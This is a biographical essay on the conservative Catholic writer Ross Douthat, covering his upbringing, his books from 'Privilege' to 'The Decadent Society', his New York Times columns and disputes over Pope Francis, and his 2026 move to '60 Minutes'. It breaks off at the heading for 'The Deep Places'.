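# Ross Douthat: his career, his books, and how he came to write about artificial intelligence

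## Harvard, The Atlantic and the first two books, 2002 to 2009

Ross Douthat (born 1979) is an American conservative and Catholic writer. He is a correspondent for the CBS News programme "60 Minutes". Since October 2026 he has also written a weekly column for The Free Press, an online publication founded by Bari Weiss, who is now editor-in-chief of CBS News. Katz (2026) reported the new column in *Ross Douthat Joins The Free Press as Weekly Columnist* on the day Douthat announced it. He was previously an opinion columnist at The New York Times for seventeen years. He published seven books between 2005 and 2025. The first two, a memoir of Harvard and a programme for the Republican Party, are about class in America.

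### From New Haven to The Atlantic

Douthat grew up in New Haven, Connecticut. As a student, he called himself the only Republican in a "staunch, hardline-Democrat family" in *Move Over Limbaugh* (2001), a short profile in the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson. *Ross Douthat's conservative conservatism* (Gibson, 2020), however, describes parents who began on the left, moved rightward and subscribed to First Things, a conservative religious journal. Douthat told Gibson that the journal's editor, Richard John Neuhaus, helped draw him into conservatism, and he admitted to mildly rebelling against the liberal private schools he attended.

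The family also changed churches. His mother, who grew up Episcopalian (the American branch of Anglicanism), had a mystical experience at a sermon by Grace James, a Pentecostal faith healer. Pentecostals are Protestants who expect healings and other direct acts of the Holy Spirit in worship. For three years the family followed James to Elks lodges and school cafeterias around New England. They then tried one evangelical or charismatic congregation after another, and entered the Catholic Church when Douthat was 17. Catholicism suited Douthat, who told Gibson that he had never reacted well to people who put a hand on his shoulder and asked for his testimony, and that he wanted a church where he could sit at the back and memorise the prayers.

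He entered Harvard in 1998, studied history and literature, and graduated in 2002. He edited the Salient, the conservative student paper, and wrote a column for the Crimson. First Things' *Then there's this, from the March 2001 Public Square* (2009) quotes a column mocking a Harvard mailing that avoided Christmas and wished people a "happy millennial observance". In an interview with the Crimson just after he turned 22, he called himself a conservative "in the aesthetic sense", meaning that he romanticised the past, and compared the United States to Rome, with its "splendor and decadence". For a writing class, he had written a novella about a student "allergic to technology" who types his essays on a manual typewriter and falls in with people disillusioned with modernity.

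Douthat joined The Atlantic in the autumn of 2002 and left in April 2009 as a senior editor. Much of his writing in those years appeared online. Cato Unbound's *Ross Douthat*, a contributor's note from the middle of the period, lists The American Scene, a blog he ran with the journalist Reihan Salam. He later blogged for The Atlantic's site and often appeared on Bloggingheads.tv, where pairs of commentators argued on video. He had interned at National Review, the conservative magazine that William F. Buckley Jr. founded, and became its film critic in 2007.

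The New York Times hired Douthat in 2009 to succeed William Kristol. At 29, he was the youngest regular columnist in the paper's history. *A Distinct ‘Privilege’*, by The Harvard Crimson's student editors, welcomed the choice and credited him with a reputation as "an independent thinker and reformer". A good part of that reputation came from two books.

### "Privilege" (2005)

Douthat was 25 when "Privilege: Harvard and the Education of the Ruling Class" came out. The book criticizes meritocracy, a system that allots places and power by tested ability and achievement rather than birth, for what it does to the people who win. In a passage quoted in *Privilege (Twice!), Class, and Collectivism* (2015), a sociology blog post, Douthat writes that ruling classes have always believed in their right to rule, but they once understood their position to be an accident of birth. Harvard students have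 no such reason for modesty, because they passed a test to get in. They are confident, in a line Taylor quotes in *A Tale of Two Schools*, that "they rule because they deserve to rule, because they are the best."

Douthat thinks the belief is largely false, because the test favours people who already have money. He says a person at an Ivy League college, or one that imitates the Ivies, is twenty-five times as likely to meet a wealthy student as a poor one. Racial and ethnic diversity hides this, because students who look different from one another come from the same income bracket. Meritocracy is therefore an "ideological veneer", in the phrase Gibson quotes, over social and economic stratification.

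The other half of the argument is about what the winners learn. Douthat told Lopez (2005), in the interview *Harvard Gone Wild*, that he had left with a smattering of academic knowledge and had learned a great deal about how to compete. Harvard struck him as depoliticised, a place where students, faculty and administrators all cared first about careers. He did not make the usual conservative complaint that left-wing professors had indoctrinated him, and he sometimes wished for a few more Trotskyists in place of the future investment bankers. He said people with no connection to Harvard should care because graduates of a small network of colleges still dominated law, finance and entertainment.

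Most of his examples are small and comic. *The Ruling Class*, Grynbaum's review in the Crimson, lists some of the ways students got high marks with little work. They sent teaching assistants a deliberately garbled e-mail attachment to gain time on a paper, or formed study groups so that nobody had to do all the reading. Douthat admits that he cut corners too. He also tried to join the Porcellian, the most exclusive of Harvard's all-male clubs, and survived two rounds of cuts before it turned him down. During the selection he attended parties at alumni estates where servants circulated and old men told racist jokes. A darker chapter follows Suzanne Pomey, a popular student who embezzled money from a campus theatre company. The Washingtonian piece *Privilege* puts the amount at $91,000. Douthat dwells on how much her classmates enjoyed her fall.

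Douthat's response to a 2001 protest at Harvard shows how far his politics had moved from standard conservatism. Student activists occupied a university building for three weeks to demand higher pay for campus workers. Douthat writes in the book that he abhorred most of their ideas and nearly all their tactics, and the Crimson's 2001 profile of him lists the living wage among the causes he attacked in print. The Yale Daily News reviewer therefore went too far in reading the book as siding with the activists. Douthat does grant that they, like him, thought something was wrong with "the entire culture of meritocracy and achievement and cheerful capitalism".

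Taylor reports that reviews were mostly favourable, though Slate's was harsh. The most common objection was that Douthat offered no cure. Grynbaum called the book enjoyable as a memoir but said its nearly 300 pages offered no way to reform the system. This is not quite fair, since his own review mentions that Douthat wanted a great books curriculum like Columbia's. The objection does hold for admissions, because a new curriculum would not change who gets in. The Yale reviewer disliked the unbroken gloom and the boasting, especially in an anecdote about swimming naked with Buckley, and suspected that Douthat had simply fallen in with a bad crowd.

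Douthat was also open to the criticism that he was complaining about a college that had taken him to The Atlantic and a book contract by his mid-twenties. He anticipated this, writing near the end of "Privilege" that the book came "as much in ambition as in idealism". Koganzon (2010), writing in The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, made the most searching version of the criticism. By then several writers had published accounts of how an elite college had corrupted them, and she traced the fashion to "Privilege". Each author, she wrote, admits to gaming the system from childhood and then asks for sympathy as its victim. She also argued that the hero of a memoir has to suffer, so the son of an affluent family presents himself as an outsider among the even richer. But she exempted Douthat from one charge, because he alone among these writers showed affection for his classmates,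 and he dedicated the book to them.

None of this affects the claim about income, whose truth doesn't depend on who makes it, but it does weaken the claims about character. Douthat's evidence that meritocracy breeds complacency is four years among people he happened to know at one college. A reader cannot tell from it whether an aristocracy or a state university would have produced humbler twenty-year-olds. Gibson notes that the attack on meritocracy was fairly esoteric in 2005 and that both left and right had taken it up by 2020.

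### "Grand New Party" (2008)

"Privilege" barely discusses the people whom the selection leaves behind. Douthat turned to them in November 2005, when he and Salam, also a Harvard graduate, published *The Party of Sam's Club* in The Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine. They later expanded the essay into a book, *Grand New Party* (Douthat and Salam, 2008). The essay's title borrows a line from Tim Pawlenty, then governor of Minnesota, who wanted the Republicans to be the party of Sam's Club, a discount store chain, and not just of the country club. "Sam's Club Republicans" became the label for the working-class Republican voters they wanted the party to serve. *The Case for Sam's Club Republicanism*, a review published by the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, describes these voters as financially insecure but not poor, living in the outer suburbs and more likely to work in health care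 or office administration than on a farm.

The essay starts from a mismatch between the Republican Party and its voters. In 2005 the Pew Research Center sorted the electorate into nine groups. The affluent, pro-business "Enterprisers" at the core of Republican support made up 11 percent of registered voters. Two other dependable groups, Social Conservatives and Pro-Government Conservatives, together made up 23 percent. Both distrusted big business and wanted the government to do more about economic risk. President George W. Bush had meanwhile used his political capital to push for private Social Security accounts, which appealed mainly to people who already owned shares.

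Douthat and Salam accept the left's diagnosis that returns to capital had risen while returns to labour had fallen, and that global trade hits those at the bottom hardest. To this they add the decline of the two-parent family, which they present as mostly a working-class event. By their figures, the share of women between 25 and 34 who were single parents was 5 percent in the best-educated third both in the 1960s and four decades later, but rose from 7 to 20 percent in the least-educated third. They cite the economist Gary Burtless, who attributed 21 percent of the growth in inequality between 1979 and 1996 to the decline in married-couple families. In their account, insecure work makes marriages harder to sustain, and children from broken families have a harder time reaching secure work. They therefore regard stable families and safe streets as economic interests, and reject the left-wing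 writer Thomas Frank's argument in "What's the Matter with Kansas?" that voters who care about "values" are being fooled out of their economic interests.

If the circle can turn downward, policy might turn it the other way, and most of the proposals try to do that by paying for family life:

- **Children.** A larger child tax credit, aimed at married couples, or else a cash bonus for births. The model was Quebec, which had paid about $500 for a first child, $1,000 for a second and $8,000 in instalments for each one after that. One estimate credited the scheme with a 15 percent rise in the birth rate.
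- **Parents at home.** Pension credits for years of household labour, and tuition credits for years spent raising children, which the essay compares to veterans' benefits.
- **Wages.** Subsidies for low-paid single men, partly to make them more marriageable, and more respect and training for skilled trades.
- **Health care.** Compulsory insurance of the kind Mitt Romney was then proposing in Massachusetts, no longer tied to a job. Gibson adds that the book would have the wealthy pay more of their own medical bills.

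David Brooks, the Times columnist, called the book "the best single roadmap of where the party should and is likely to head". The Democratic Strategist's *A New Deal For the GOP?* (2008) described this line as the book's biggest media boost to date. Salam had worked for Brooks as a research assistant and called him a godfather of this kind of conservatism, according to America's Future's *The Wonks of Sam’s Club*.

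Unlike Brooks, The New Republic's *Will The Republicans Go Sam's Club?* doubted that the party would ever embrace Douthat and Salam's agenda, though it agreed with them about the party's problems. Libertarians rejected the agenda. Reason's *The Republican Civil War* thought it more likely to produce a realignment in the Democrats' favor, and complained that Douthat and Salam credited Bush's education law for Republican gains in 2002 that probably owed more to the attacks of September 11.

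For some years the doubters looked right. Pawlenty dropped out of the presidential race in August 2011, and Robin (2011) declared the idea dead in *Sam's Club Republicanism Died Because It Never Had a Life to Live*. In a June 2017 column, excerpted in Goddard's (2017) *The Republican Party Rejects Conservatism*, Brooks himself lamented that Republican politicians had ignored the reformers' health plans when they set out to repeal President Obama's law.

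Voters without a college degree moved to the Republicans anyway. National exit polls showed Barack Obama winning them by about 53 percent to 46 in 2008 and Donald Trump winning them by about 56 to 42 in 2024, a shift of about 20 points in the margin. The essay had named Minnesota and Iowa as states where a pro-family agenda might win over working-class whites. Iowa, which Obama carried twice, voted for Trump three times, while Minnesota stayed Democratic. Gibson identifies Trump's white working-class supporters as the people Douthat had written about in 2008, and reports that Douthat sympathises with their economic desperation while acknowledging that some of their support for Trump involves racism and xenophobia.

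The party seriously adopted only one item of the programme, a larger child tax credit. The Republican tax law of 2017 doubled the credit from $1,000 to $2,000, and the law of 2025 raised it to $2,200. The 2025 law also puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. This loosely resembles the baby bonus, but families cannot spend the money on a baby's expenses. Neither law contains the wage subsidies, the pension credits or the tuition credits for parents. On health care, the party opposed what the programme proposed. Democrats made insurance compulsory in 2010 without a Republican vote, and the 2017 law cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero.

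That is awkward for the book, because Douthat and Salam had argued that Republicans needed such policies to keep these voters. Early in their essay, they had noted that the party's working-class supporters tended to oppose freer trade, changes to Social Security and guest-worker schemes, and this is a better guide to what happened. Trump ran in 2016 on tariffs, a promise to leave Social Security alone and much tighter immigration controls. Douthat and Salam had read the same survey, but they considered global trade largely beneficial and wanted to postpone Social Security reform, not abandon it.

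## Columnist at The New York Times, 2009 to 2026

Douthat replaced William Kristol, who lasted only a year as a Times columnist and had been editor of The Weekly Standard when it published the Sam's Club essay. Christianity Today printed the memo that introduced Douthat to the Times staff in March 2009. According to the memo, he would join the Washington bureau in mid-April, write mostly online at first, and then take the Monday slot opposite the liberal economist Paul Krugman. The memo's writer admitted to stumbling over Douthat's name and gave the pronunciation as "Dow-thut". Douthat's age record still stood in January 2018, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Ross Douthat on Narrative and Religion* (2018).

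### A conservative for liberal readers

Most of the column's readers were to Douthat's left politically, and he wrote with them in mind. James Joyner, the founder of the blog Outside the Beltway, reports in a comment under its post *Douthat Moves to TV* that Douthat described his role as explaining conservative ideology to liberals.

"Ten Theses on Immigration" appeared in 2016, the year Trump won the presidency on a promise to build a border wall. According to *The Douthat Decade*, an admirer's tribute in First Things, Douthat made a cultural case for restricting immigration, then a political case for readers whom the first had not persuaded. "Native backlash against perceived cultural transformation is very powerful," he wrote, and a politics that ignores it will fail. He also distinguished between immigration that comes in waves, which he thought encourages assimilation, and continuous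 immigration, which he thought limits it.

Douthat opposed Trump, and in May 2017 he argued in his column that the cabinet should remove Trump for childishness, which went further than most Democrats in Congress. He proposed using the 25th Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to do the job. The proposal was hopeless in practice because it relied on Trump's own appointees and, if Trump had objected, would have needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress. Gladnick (2026), in *Flashback 2017*, cited the column as proof that Douthat does not deserve to be called a conservative.

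In June 2020 the Times published an op-ed by Senator Tom Cotton that called for military force against protesters. The staff revolted, and the opinion editor, James Bennet, left. Douthat responded with what Gibson calls a disquieted column about how liberalism and the liberal media were changing. In another column he questioned whether only Republicans were turning against democracy. Linker, in *Are Republicans the only ones abandoning democracy?*, conceded that critics who thought Douthat was too easy on Republicans had a point, but valued the way the column rearranged familiar categories.

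Douthat had wanted Trump out of office in 2017, but days before the 2024 election he declined in print to choose between Trump and Kamala Harris. Meyer (2026), in *Don't Believe the Ross Douthat Hype*, an essay for The Nation, treats this as typical. Many of the attacks on Douthat since then start from that refusal.

### "Bad Religion" (2012)

Douthat hedged least when he wrote about religion. Three years into the job he published "Bad Religion: How We Became a Nation of Heretics", in which he argues that Americans remain religious but that much of what they believe is a distorted Christianity, and that the distortions do more damage than either piety or unbelief. He was disagreeing both with secular liberals, who complained that the United States had too much religion, and with conservative Christians, who complained that it had too little.

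He calls the distortions heresies, by which he means beliefs that grow out of Christianity but keep only part of its traditional teaching. Orthodox Christians accept claims that are in tension with each other, such as that Jesus is both fully God and fully man, and that the world is good but fallen. Heretics remove the tension by dropping one of the claims.

The first half of the book is a history of decline. Douthat begins in the years after the Second World War, when churches were full and Christians had intellectual and public standing. His representatives of the period are the Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, the evangelist Billy Graham, the Catholic bishop and television preacher Fulton Sheen, and the black churches that produced Martin Luther King. Then the pews emptied. Gallup's surveys found that 75 percent of American Catholics had been to Mass in the previous week in 1955,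 and 54 percent in 1975. Douthat gives five causes:

- Political quarrels, above all over Vietnam, split congregations.
- The contraceptive pill made Christian sexual teaching look pointless.
- Wider knowledge of other cultures made Christianity's claim to unique truth look parochial.
- Growing wealth made self-denial harder to preach.
- The educated class moved away first, and took the prestige of the churches with it.

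In response, liberal Protestants and many Catholics adapted their teaching to the times, and their churches shrank fastest. Evangelicals and conservative Catholics resisted and kept more of their members. But Douthat thinks tying themselves to the Republican Party hurt them, because it made Christianity look like the religious wing of a political movement.

Four heresies filled the space, and Douthat gives each a chapter. In the first, scholars and novelists search for a "real" Jesus behind the gospels, usually one who resembles them. The second is the prosperity gospel of preachers such as Joel Osteen, who teach that God wants believers to be rich; Douthat connects it to the borrowing that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. The third is the "God within" of Oprah Winfrey and Elizabeth Gilbert's memoir "Eat, Pray, Love", in which listening to God is hard to distinguish from listening to oneself.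 The last is a nationalism that gives America the role of the church, either in the hope that the country will redeem the world or in the fear that enemies within have betrayed its founding.

A historian would first object that none of this is new. Thomas Jefferson cut the miracles out of his gospels, and Americans were preaching health and wealth through right thinking in the nineteenth century. Douthat agrees that the country always had heretics, but replies that it used to have strong orthodox churches to argue with them. His argument therefore depends heavily on how orthodox the churches of the 1950s were, and high attendance is weak evidence of that. He also uses midcentury America as his standard, though it is a very small sample of Christianity. Massimo Faggioli, a historian of theology at Villanova University and a persistent critic, faults Douthat's work as a whole for the same narrowness.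 He writes in Commonweal, a liberal Catholic magazine, that Douthat has not had the time or patience for theology or church history before 1800 or outside the West.

Some parts of the book have held up better than others. The share of American adults with no religious affiliation rose from about 20 percent in 2012 to about 29 percent in the early 2020s, according to the Pew Research Center, so "too little religion" now looks like a better description than Douthat allowed. But Pew also finds that most of the unaffiliated believe in God or some higher power, which is closer to his picture than to a secular one. Paula White, a prosperity preacher, prayed at Trump's inauguration in 2017.

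### The dispute over Pope Francis

When Douthat started at the Times in 2009, he told the interviewer Charlie Rose that Catholics owe the papacy "a certain kind of deference" even where they don't owe it explicit agreement. Commonweal sets that remark beside the headlines of five of his columns from 2015 to 2019, including "Pope Francis Is Beloved. His Papacy Might Be a Disaster". Faggioli concludes that Francis was Douthat's second antagonist, after the liberal establishment.

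The quarrel was over whether divorced and remarried Catholics could receive communion. In Catholic teaching, a valid marriage between two baptised people lasts until one of them dies, even if they get a civil divorce. A church court can grant an annulment, a finding that the marriage was never valid. The church considers a Catholic who divorces and remarries without an annulment still married to the first spouse, and regards the second union as adultery. Someone conscious of a grave sin must confess before receiving communion, and a valid confession requires the intention to stop. In 1981 Pope John Paul II reaffirmed that such couples could therefore receive communion only if they separated or, if they had a serious reason to stay together, such as children, gave up sex.

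In 2014 the German cardinal Walter Kasper proposed letting some remarried Catholics return to communion after a period of penance. Pope Francis called bishops to Rome that autumn and again in October 2015 for a Synod on the Family, where they argued about the idea. During the second meeting, on 17 October, Douthat published "The Plot to Change Catholicism". He wrote that the chief plotter was the pope himself, who wanted the change and was steering the synod towards it.

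A group of Catholic academics, including Faggioli, responded with an open letter to the Times. They complained that Douthat had "no professional qualifications for writing on the subject", that he forced Catholicism into a partisan political story, and that accusing fellow Catholics of heresy could have serious consequences for the accused. That same month he gave the Erasmus Lecture, sponsored annually by First Things, on the crisis of conservative Catholicism. He said conservatives had told themselves that John Paul II and Benedict XVI had settled the arguments that followed the Second Vatican Council, the 1960s meeting of bishops that reformed the church, but Francis's election had shown that those arguments were still open. He added that conservatives had relied so heavily on papal authority that they hardly knew what to do with a pope they disagreed with.

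Douthat replied to the academics in a column, "Letter to the Catholic Academy". He agreed that he was no theologian, but said that Catholicism is not an esoteric religion whose teachings only scholars can read. Supporters of the change said it would affect only discipline, the church's practical rules, and not the doctrine of marriage. Douthat thought this impossible. If the second union is adultery, he argued, then giving communion to people who intend to continue it means either that adultery is no longer grave or that grave sin is no longer a barrier. If it is not adultery, the first marriage must somehow have ended.

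The best answer to Douthat is that some remarried Catholics may not be fully guilty. Catholic teaching says that a grave act cuts a person off from God only if it is done with full knowledge and free consent. A woman whose second husband would leave her and their children if she refused him may not be fully free, so a priest could judge her case without denying that marriage is permanent. Pope Francis argued roughly this in *Amoris Laetitia*, his April 2016 document on the family, and added in a footnote that help for people in such situations may "in certain cases" include the sacraments. Four cardinals asked him to say plainly whether the old rule still stood, and he did not reply. Bishops in Germany and Malta then allowed some remarried Catholics to receive communion, while bishops in Poland continued to refuse it.

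"To Change the Church: Pope Francis and the Future of Catholicism" (2018) is Douthat's account of these events and where they might lead. He argues that Francis chose ambiguity because he couldn't get a clear change through the synod, and that a church which teaches different things about marriage in different countries is on its way to breaking up. He considers two historical parallels. In the fourth century, the bishop Athanasius held out against much of the hierarchy over Arianism, the teaching that Christ was less than fully God, and won. In the seventeenth century, the Jesuits, who made allowances for ordinary sinners, quarreled with the strict Jansenists, whom popes condemned. The second parallel is less comfortable for Douthat because it likens conservatives to the Jansenists, who lost.

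Faggioli debated Douthat at Fordham University in 2018 and writes in Commonweal that he was astonished at how little Douthat engaged with the sources of Francis's teaching. He offers the story in John's gospel of Jesus and the Samaritan woman, who had had five husbands, as a model for the patience Francis was asking of priests. He also says that Douthat never proved that Francis threatened doctrine. This last charge is too strong, because the 2015 letter does contain an argument, which the point about credentials does not refute. But Douthat underrated the old and orthodox distinction between a sin and a sinner's guilt. A tribute in First Things credits his columns with doing as much as anything to blunt the attacks on church teaching, while admitting that his irony and even-handedness made him an odd Athanasius.

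No national church had broken with Rome when Francis died in April 2025. The disagreement over communion outlived him.

### The last column

On 28 July 2026 Nick Bilton, the new executive producer of "60 Minutes", told his staff in a memo that Douthat would join them as a correspondent. The programme was short of correspondents. Noveck (2026) reports in *60 Minutes hires new lineup including Ross Douthat, Norah O’Donnell* that since the spring Bari Weiss had removed the previous executive producer and CBS had let three correspondents go, including Scott Pelley, who had confronted his bosses over the changes. A fourth, Anderson Cooper, chose to leave. The three dismissed correspondents accused CBS executives of trying to slant their work politically, which the network denied.

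Douthat's farewell column appeared on 8 August under the headline "Who Are the Good Guys and the Bad Guys? I'm No Longer Sure". The column, also syndicated as *Who are the good guys and the bad guys?*, begins with the idea that a columnist needs a main antagonist. His had been the elite consensus of Barack Obama's first years as president, which he describes as socially permissive, cosmopolitan, hawkish and multilateral abroad, and confident that a meritocratic elite could guide a globalising world. The consensus included Democrats, Silicon Valley executives and some Republican consultants.

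He gives several reasons for having opposed the consensus. He was religious and against abortion, and he had doubts about mass immigration and legal marijuana. He was certain that Republicans would fail if they became a second culturally liberal party, one that favored free markets. He also thought the consensus had so few critics inside the elite that its supporters never knew when to stop. "Privilege" makes the same complaint about people on campus who believe they have earned their position, and here he applies it to the government.

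The consensus then collapsed, partly for the reasons he expected, and he could no longer tell whom to oppose. In his view, Trump's second administration had been "corrupt and bullying and destabilizing" and had stumbled into a war in the Middle East, while the old centre-left had learned nothing from its defeats. The rising socialist left reminded him of "peak woke", the years around 2020, which he calls a McCarthyite experience. Artificial intelligence made it even harder to tell whom to oppose. He wrote that journalists at such a time should ask a lot of questions before offering opinions, and that he was moving to a job where he would ask them.

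Outside the Beltway published a detailed rebuttal. Its author found the "elite consensus" too vague to argue with, attributed Trump's victories to the Electoral College and inflation rather than liberal overreach, and pointed out that no congressional committee had summoned anyone for being insufficiently woke. He was angriest about Douthat's claim that Trump has no policy legacy a Democratic successor can't easily roll back, and fairly objected that a successor cannot reverse the deaths that followed the closing of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Douthat's narrower claim, that Trump had little popularity left, held up well in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress.

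Ezra Klein, a liberal colleague at the Times, interviewed Douthat as he was leaving the paper and asked him twice what Weiss wanted from "60 Minutes". The Daily Beast reports that Douthat told Klein to invite her onto his podcast and ask her. Douthat said he wanted to do what the programme had always done well, and help people get "an accurate sense of reality itself" through interviews and investigations.

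### Admirers and critics

Kathleen Kingsbury, the Times opinion editor, wrote in her farewell note that Douthat had been "right about things early, wrong about things honestly and never, not once, boring". Poynter, which covers the news business, quoted this along with her remark that even hostile readers stayed to see how his arguments would hold up. Cowen had called him arguably the best columnist in the world in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Ross Douthat on Why Religion Makes More Sense Than You Think* (2025). In *Ross Douthat and the case for the Catholic lay intellectual*, the Jesuit priest Bill McCormick (2026) wrote that Douthat's main achievement was to show that Catholicism is still an intellectually serious way to understand the world. A hostile essay in the New Statesman (2025) mentions that the Marxist journal New Left Review had called him "the most consistently original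 mind writing about American politics" at the Times.

Meyer thinks Douthat has won undeserved trust from liberals by keeping his political preferences to himself, which gives the impression that he is weighing hard choices. Much of Meyer's evidence comes from "Interesting Times", the podcast Douthat began hosting in 2025. By Meyer's count, 83 percent of the guests were men and 83 percent were on the right. The count alone is weak evidence, since Douthat had set out to map a new political order whose leaders were mostly men of the right. Meyer makes a better point when he criticizes Douthat for leaving out money. Douthat asked the activist Christopher Rufo how he came to his views on education but didn't mention the donors who share them. He also interviewed Steve Bannon without mentioning that Bannon had recently pleaded guilty to defrauding people who gave money for a border wall. Meyer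 concedes that Douthat seems to earnestly want to understand his guests.

National Memo's *The Debased Condition Of 'Conservative' Commentary Is Everybody's Problem* (2026) described Douthat's columns as often lightweight and predictable, and at times weak on logic and fact. When CBS hired him, critics questioned his qualifications. Outside the Beltway wrote that choosing an opinion columnist over an investigative reporter reflected poorly on "60 Minutes", and The Daily Beast's *‘60 Minutes’ New Religious Zealot Says He Witnessed Miracle in a Bar* noted that he had no experience in television news production or reporting.

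### On "60 Minutes"

The season opened on 13 September 2026, and Douthat gave a closing commentary on AI. A week later the programme scheduled his interview with Patrick Clancy, whose wife at the time, Lindsay, killed their three children in 2023. According to CBS's description, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Clancy and his present wife, Rachel Danis, talk about grief, forgiveness and the strangers on TikTok who have judged him as well.

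On 1 November Douthat reported on the Senate race in Michigan, where he interviewed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed and the Republican Mike Rogers. In *Ross Douthat Should Leave Interview Gotchas To The Professionals*, Legum (2026) made fun of Douthat's voice and screen presence. Legum also objected that Douthat put El-Sayed on the defensive from the start by framing the race around whether "Middle America" wants the ideas that thrill Democrats.

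His interview with Trump, on 8 November, drew far more attention. They met at the White House three days after the Republicans lost Congress. Asked about deportations, Trump said his policy "might be too tough". Douthat ended with questions about death and heaven, and asked whether Trump could forgive his enemies if getting into heaven required it. According to Newsroom America, Trump said he probably could not, because he hated some of them and always would. The question was unusual for a political interview and reflected Douthat's interest in religion, the subject of his book "Bad Religion".

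In *Ross Douthat Praised for '60 Minutes' Trump Interview*, DePaolo (2026) collected compliments from journalists of both camps. Brit Hume of Fox News called the questioning "polite, persistent and revealing", and Chris Cillizza recommended the interview to everyone who had said Douthat was not a television reporter. In *Douthat does the weave better than Trump*, Ralston (2026) admired how Douthat followed the president's digressions and asked a pointed question after each. On social media, though, Ralston said that Trump should never get away with calling an election rigged. In *Fox Host Melts Down at Right-Wing ‘60 Minutes’ Star’s Trump Interview*, Vaillancourt (2026) reports that Fox host Emily Compagno accused Douthat of "masquerading as a journalist".

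The interview shows that Douthat can hold his own on television. People who wanted an investigative reporter could still object, because his main pieces that autumn were all based on sit-down interviews, which he had already been doing at the Times.

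## Three books on stagnation, illness and belief, 2020 to 2025

After his book on Pope Francis, Douthat published three more while at the Times, about a stagnant society, a disputed disease and the case for God. He recorded *Ross Douthat on Decadence and Dynamism* (2020) for Conversations with Tyler the day the first came out, and in it he called the Lyme disease book he was about to write a "very small attempt to work against decadence". He also ends the first book hoping for a religious revival, and in the third he tries to give people reasons to join one.

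### "The Decadent Society" (2020)

Douthat uses "decadence" to mean stagnation, institutional decay and cultural repetition in a society that is still rich. He took the idea from the historian Jacques Barzun, who insisted that the word was "a technical label" and not a slur. People in a decadent society may be busy and ambitious, but they cannot see where to go next.

Douthat dates American decadence from the moon landing in 1969. Economic growth, birth rates and trust in government all began to fall within a few years. He doesn't think this was a coincidence, because he believes Americans had always drawn energy from having a frontier. He said in the Washington Examiner's *Q&A with Ross Douthat* that by the time the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, Americans had realised or decided that space was too cold, distant and empty to be the next frontier. He concedes in Law & Liberty's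 *Stuck With Decadence* that nobody can prove this link.

He divides decadence into four parts, which he calls horsemen. The first is economic and technological stagnation, where he draws on the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon and the investor Peter Thiel. He says the American economy once grew by 4 or 5 percent a year without large deficits, but by 2020 the government had to borrow heavily to get 2 percent. He also argues that new inventions had come to change life less. The Deseret News illustrated this with a farmer from the 1900s who arrives in a 1960s suburb and is astonished by cars, television and the polio vaccine. Someone who went from 1960 to 2020 would find people still driving on roads. The New Republic's *The Modern World Disappoints Ross Douthat* lists his examples of false promise: the Fyre Festival, a luxury concert that collapsed; Theranos, a fraudulent blood-testing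 company; and Uber, which was then losing billions but has since become profitable.

Douthat uses "sterility" to mean low birth rates. As people left farms and fewer children died, birth rates fell further than demographers had expected. They thought the decline would stop at about the number of children people said they wanted, which was two or slightly more. The United States still had enough births to replace its population during George W. Bush's presidency, then fell below that level after the 2008 recession. Douthat thinks low fertility sustains itself, because an older society grows more slowly and gives less support to parents, which discourages births further. Older people also take fewer risks. He names Mormon Utah and Israel as exceptions to low fertility. Women in Israel have about three children each, and even secular families there are large.

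His example of political deadlock, or sclerosis, is Washington. By his count in early 2020, Congress had passed two major laws in a decade, President Obama's health law and Trump's tax cuts, and had gone far longer without a serious agreement on immigration or the deficit. The last horseman is repetition, which is easiest to see in films. *Comfortably Numb*, in the Claremont Review of Books, adds that only three of the 25 top-grossing films of 2019 had a new story and new characters, compared with 90 percent of the top 25s from 1950 to 1979. Douthat partly defends the baby boomers, who invented rock music and the blockbuster. He thinks their elders put up too little resistance, which left young people with nothing to argue against.

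Douthat thinks a decadent society can last for generations, whereas many earlier writers on decadence expected barbarians to arrive. He notes that Rome survived for four centuries after Caligula. The West's most likely rivals have the same troubles, since China is also ageing and slowing down. An ageing country can carry large debts because its interest rates tend to be low. Drugs, video games and pornography absorb energies that might otherwise go into crime or revolt. He observes that American teenagers drink and drive less than their parents did and have fewer pregnancies, but are more anxious and depressed.

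He therefore expects decadence to continue unless something abrupt happens. That could be a catastrophe, and his main candidate is climate change driving people from a fast-growing Africa to a shrinking Europe. It could also be a renaissance that starts with a religious revival, a political realignment or a great invention. In an interview excerpted by The American Conservative, he says Silicon Valley might begin a renaissance by putting people on Mars, but will make matters worse if it gives us twenty more years of life and we spend them in virtual-reality headsets. He would oppose some ways of ending decadence, such as creating a race of genetically enhanced people.

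The most common objection is that the stagnation isn't real. The economist Nikolai Wenzel argues in Econlib's *A Book Review of The Decadent Society* that Douthat suffers from "historical myopia", because people in the middle of a technological change rarely see how large it is. Video calls and online groceries had just helped much of the country get through the first months of Covid. Wenzel also says that falling prices for consumer goods largely make up for flat wages.

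Douthat answers that information technology is the "one great exception to decadence". In an interview with WORLD, a Christian magazine, he proposes measuring technological progress by productivity growth, which was weak during the smartphone years. This is a good reply because he claims only that progress has slowed, and Wenzel partly agrees. Wenzel also admits that housing, education and health care have become more expensive, and these costs weigh most on people who want children. The Claremont review raises the harder objection that slow growth and small families need not be signs of exhaustion, since a rich society could choose both and be happy with them. Douthat can point to the gap between the number of children people want and the number they have, but he has no equally solid evidence for the other signs of decadence on his list.

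The theory is also very flexible. Douthat told Cowen that the populist revolts of the time were more "performative and virtual than real", and in the book he compares the period to the 1930s, but with fewer street fights and more memes. Ten months later a mob stormed the Capitol. If that was a performance too, it is hard to say what would count against his theory. The demographic chapter has held up best. American women now have about 1.6 children each, and China's population has been shrinking since 2022. In the Law & Liberty interview, Douthat said it would not surprise him if the book described 1970 to 2020 accurately and the next twenty years badly. Artificial intelligence later made him take that possibility more seriously.

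### "The Deep Places" (2021)

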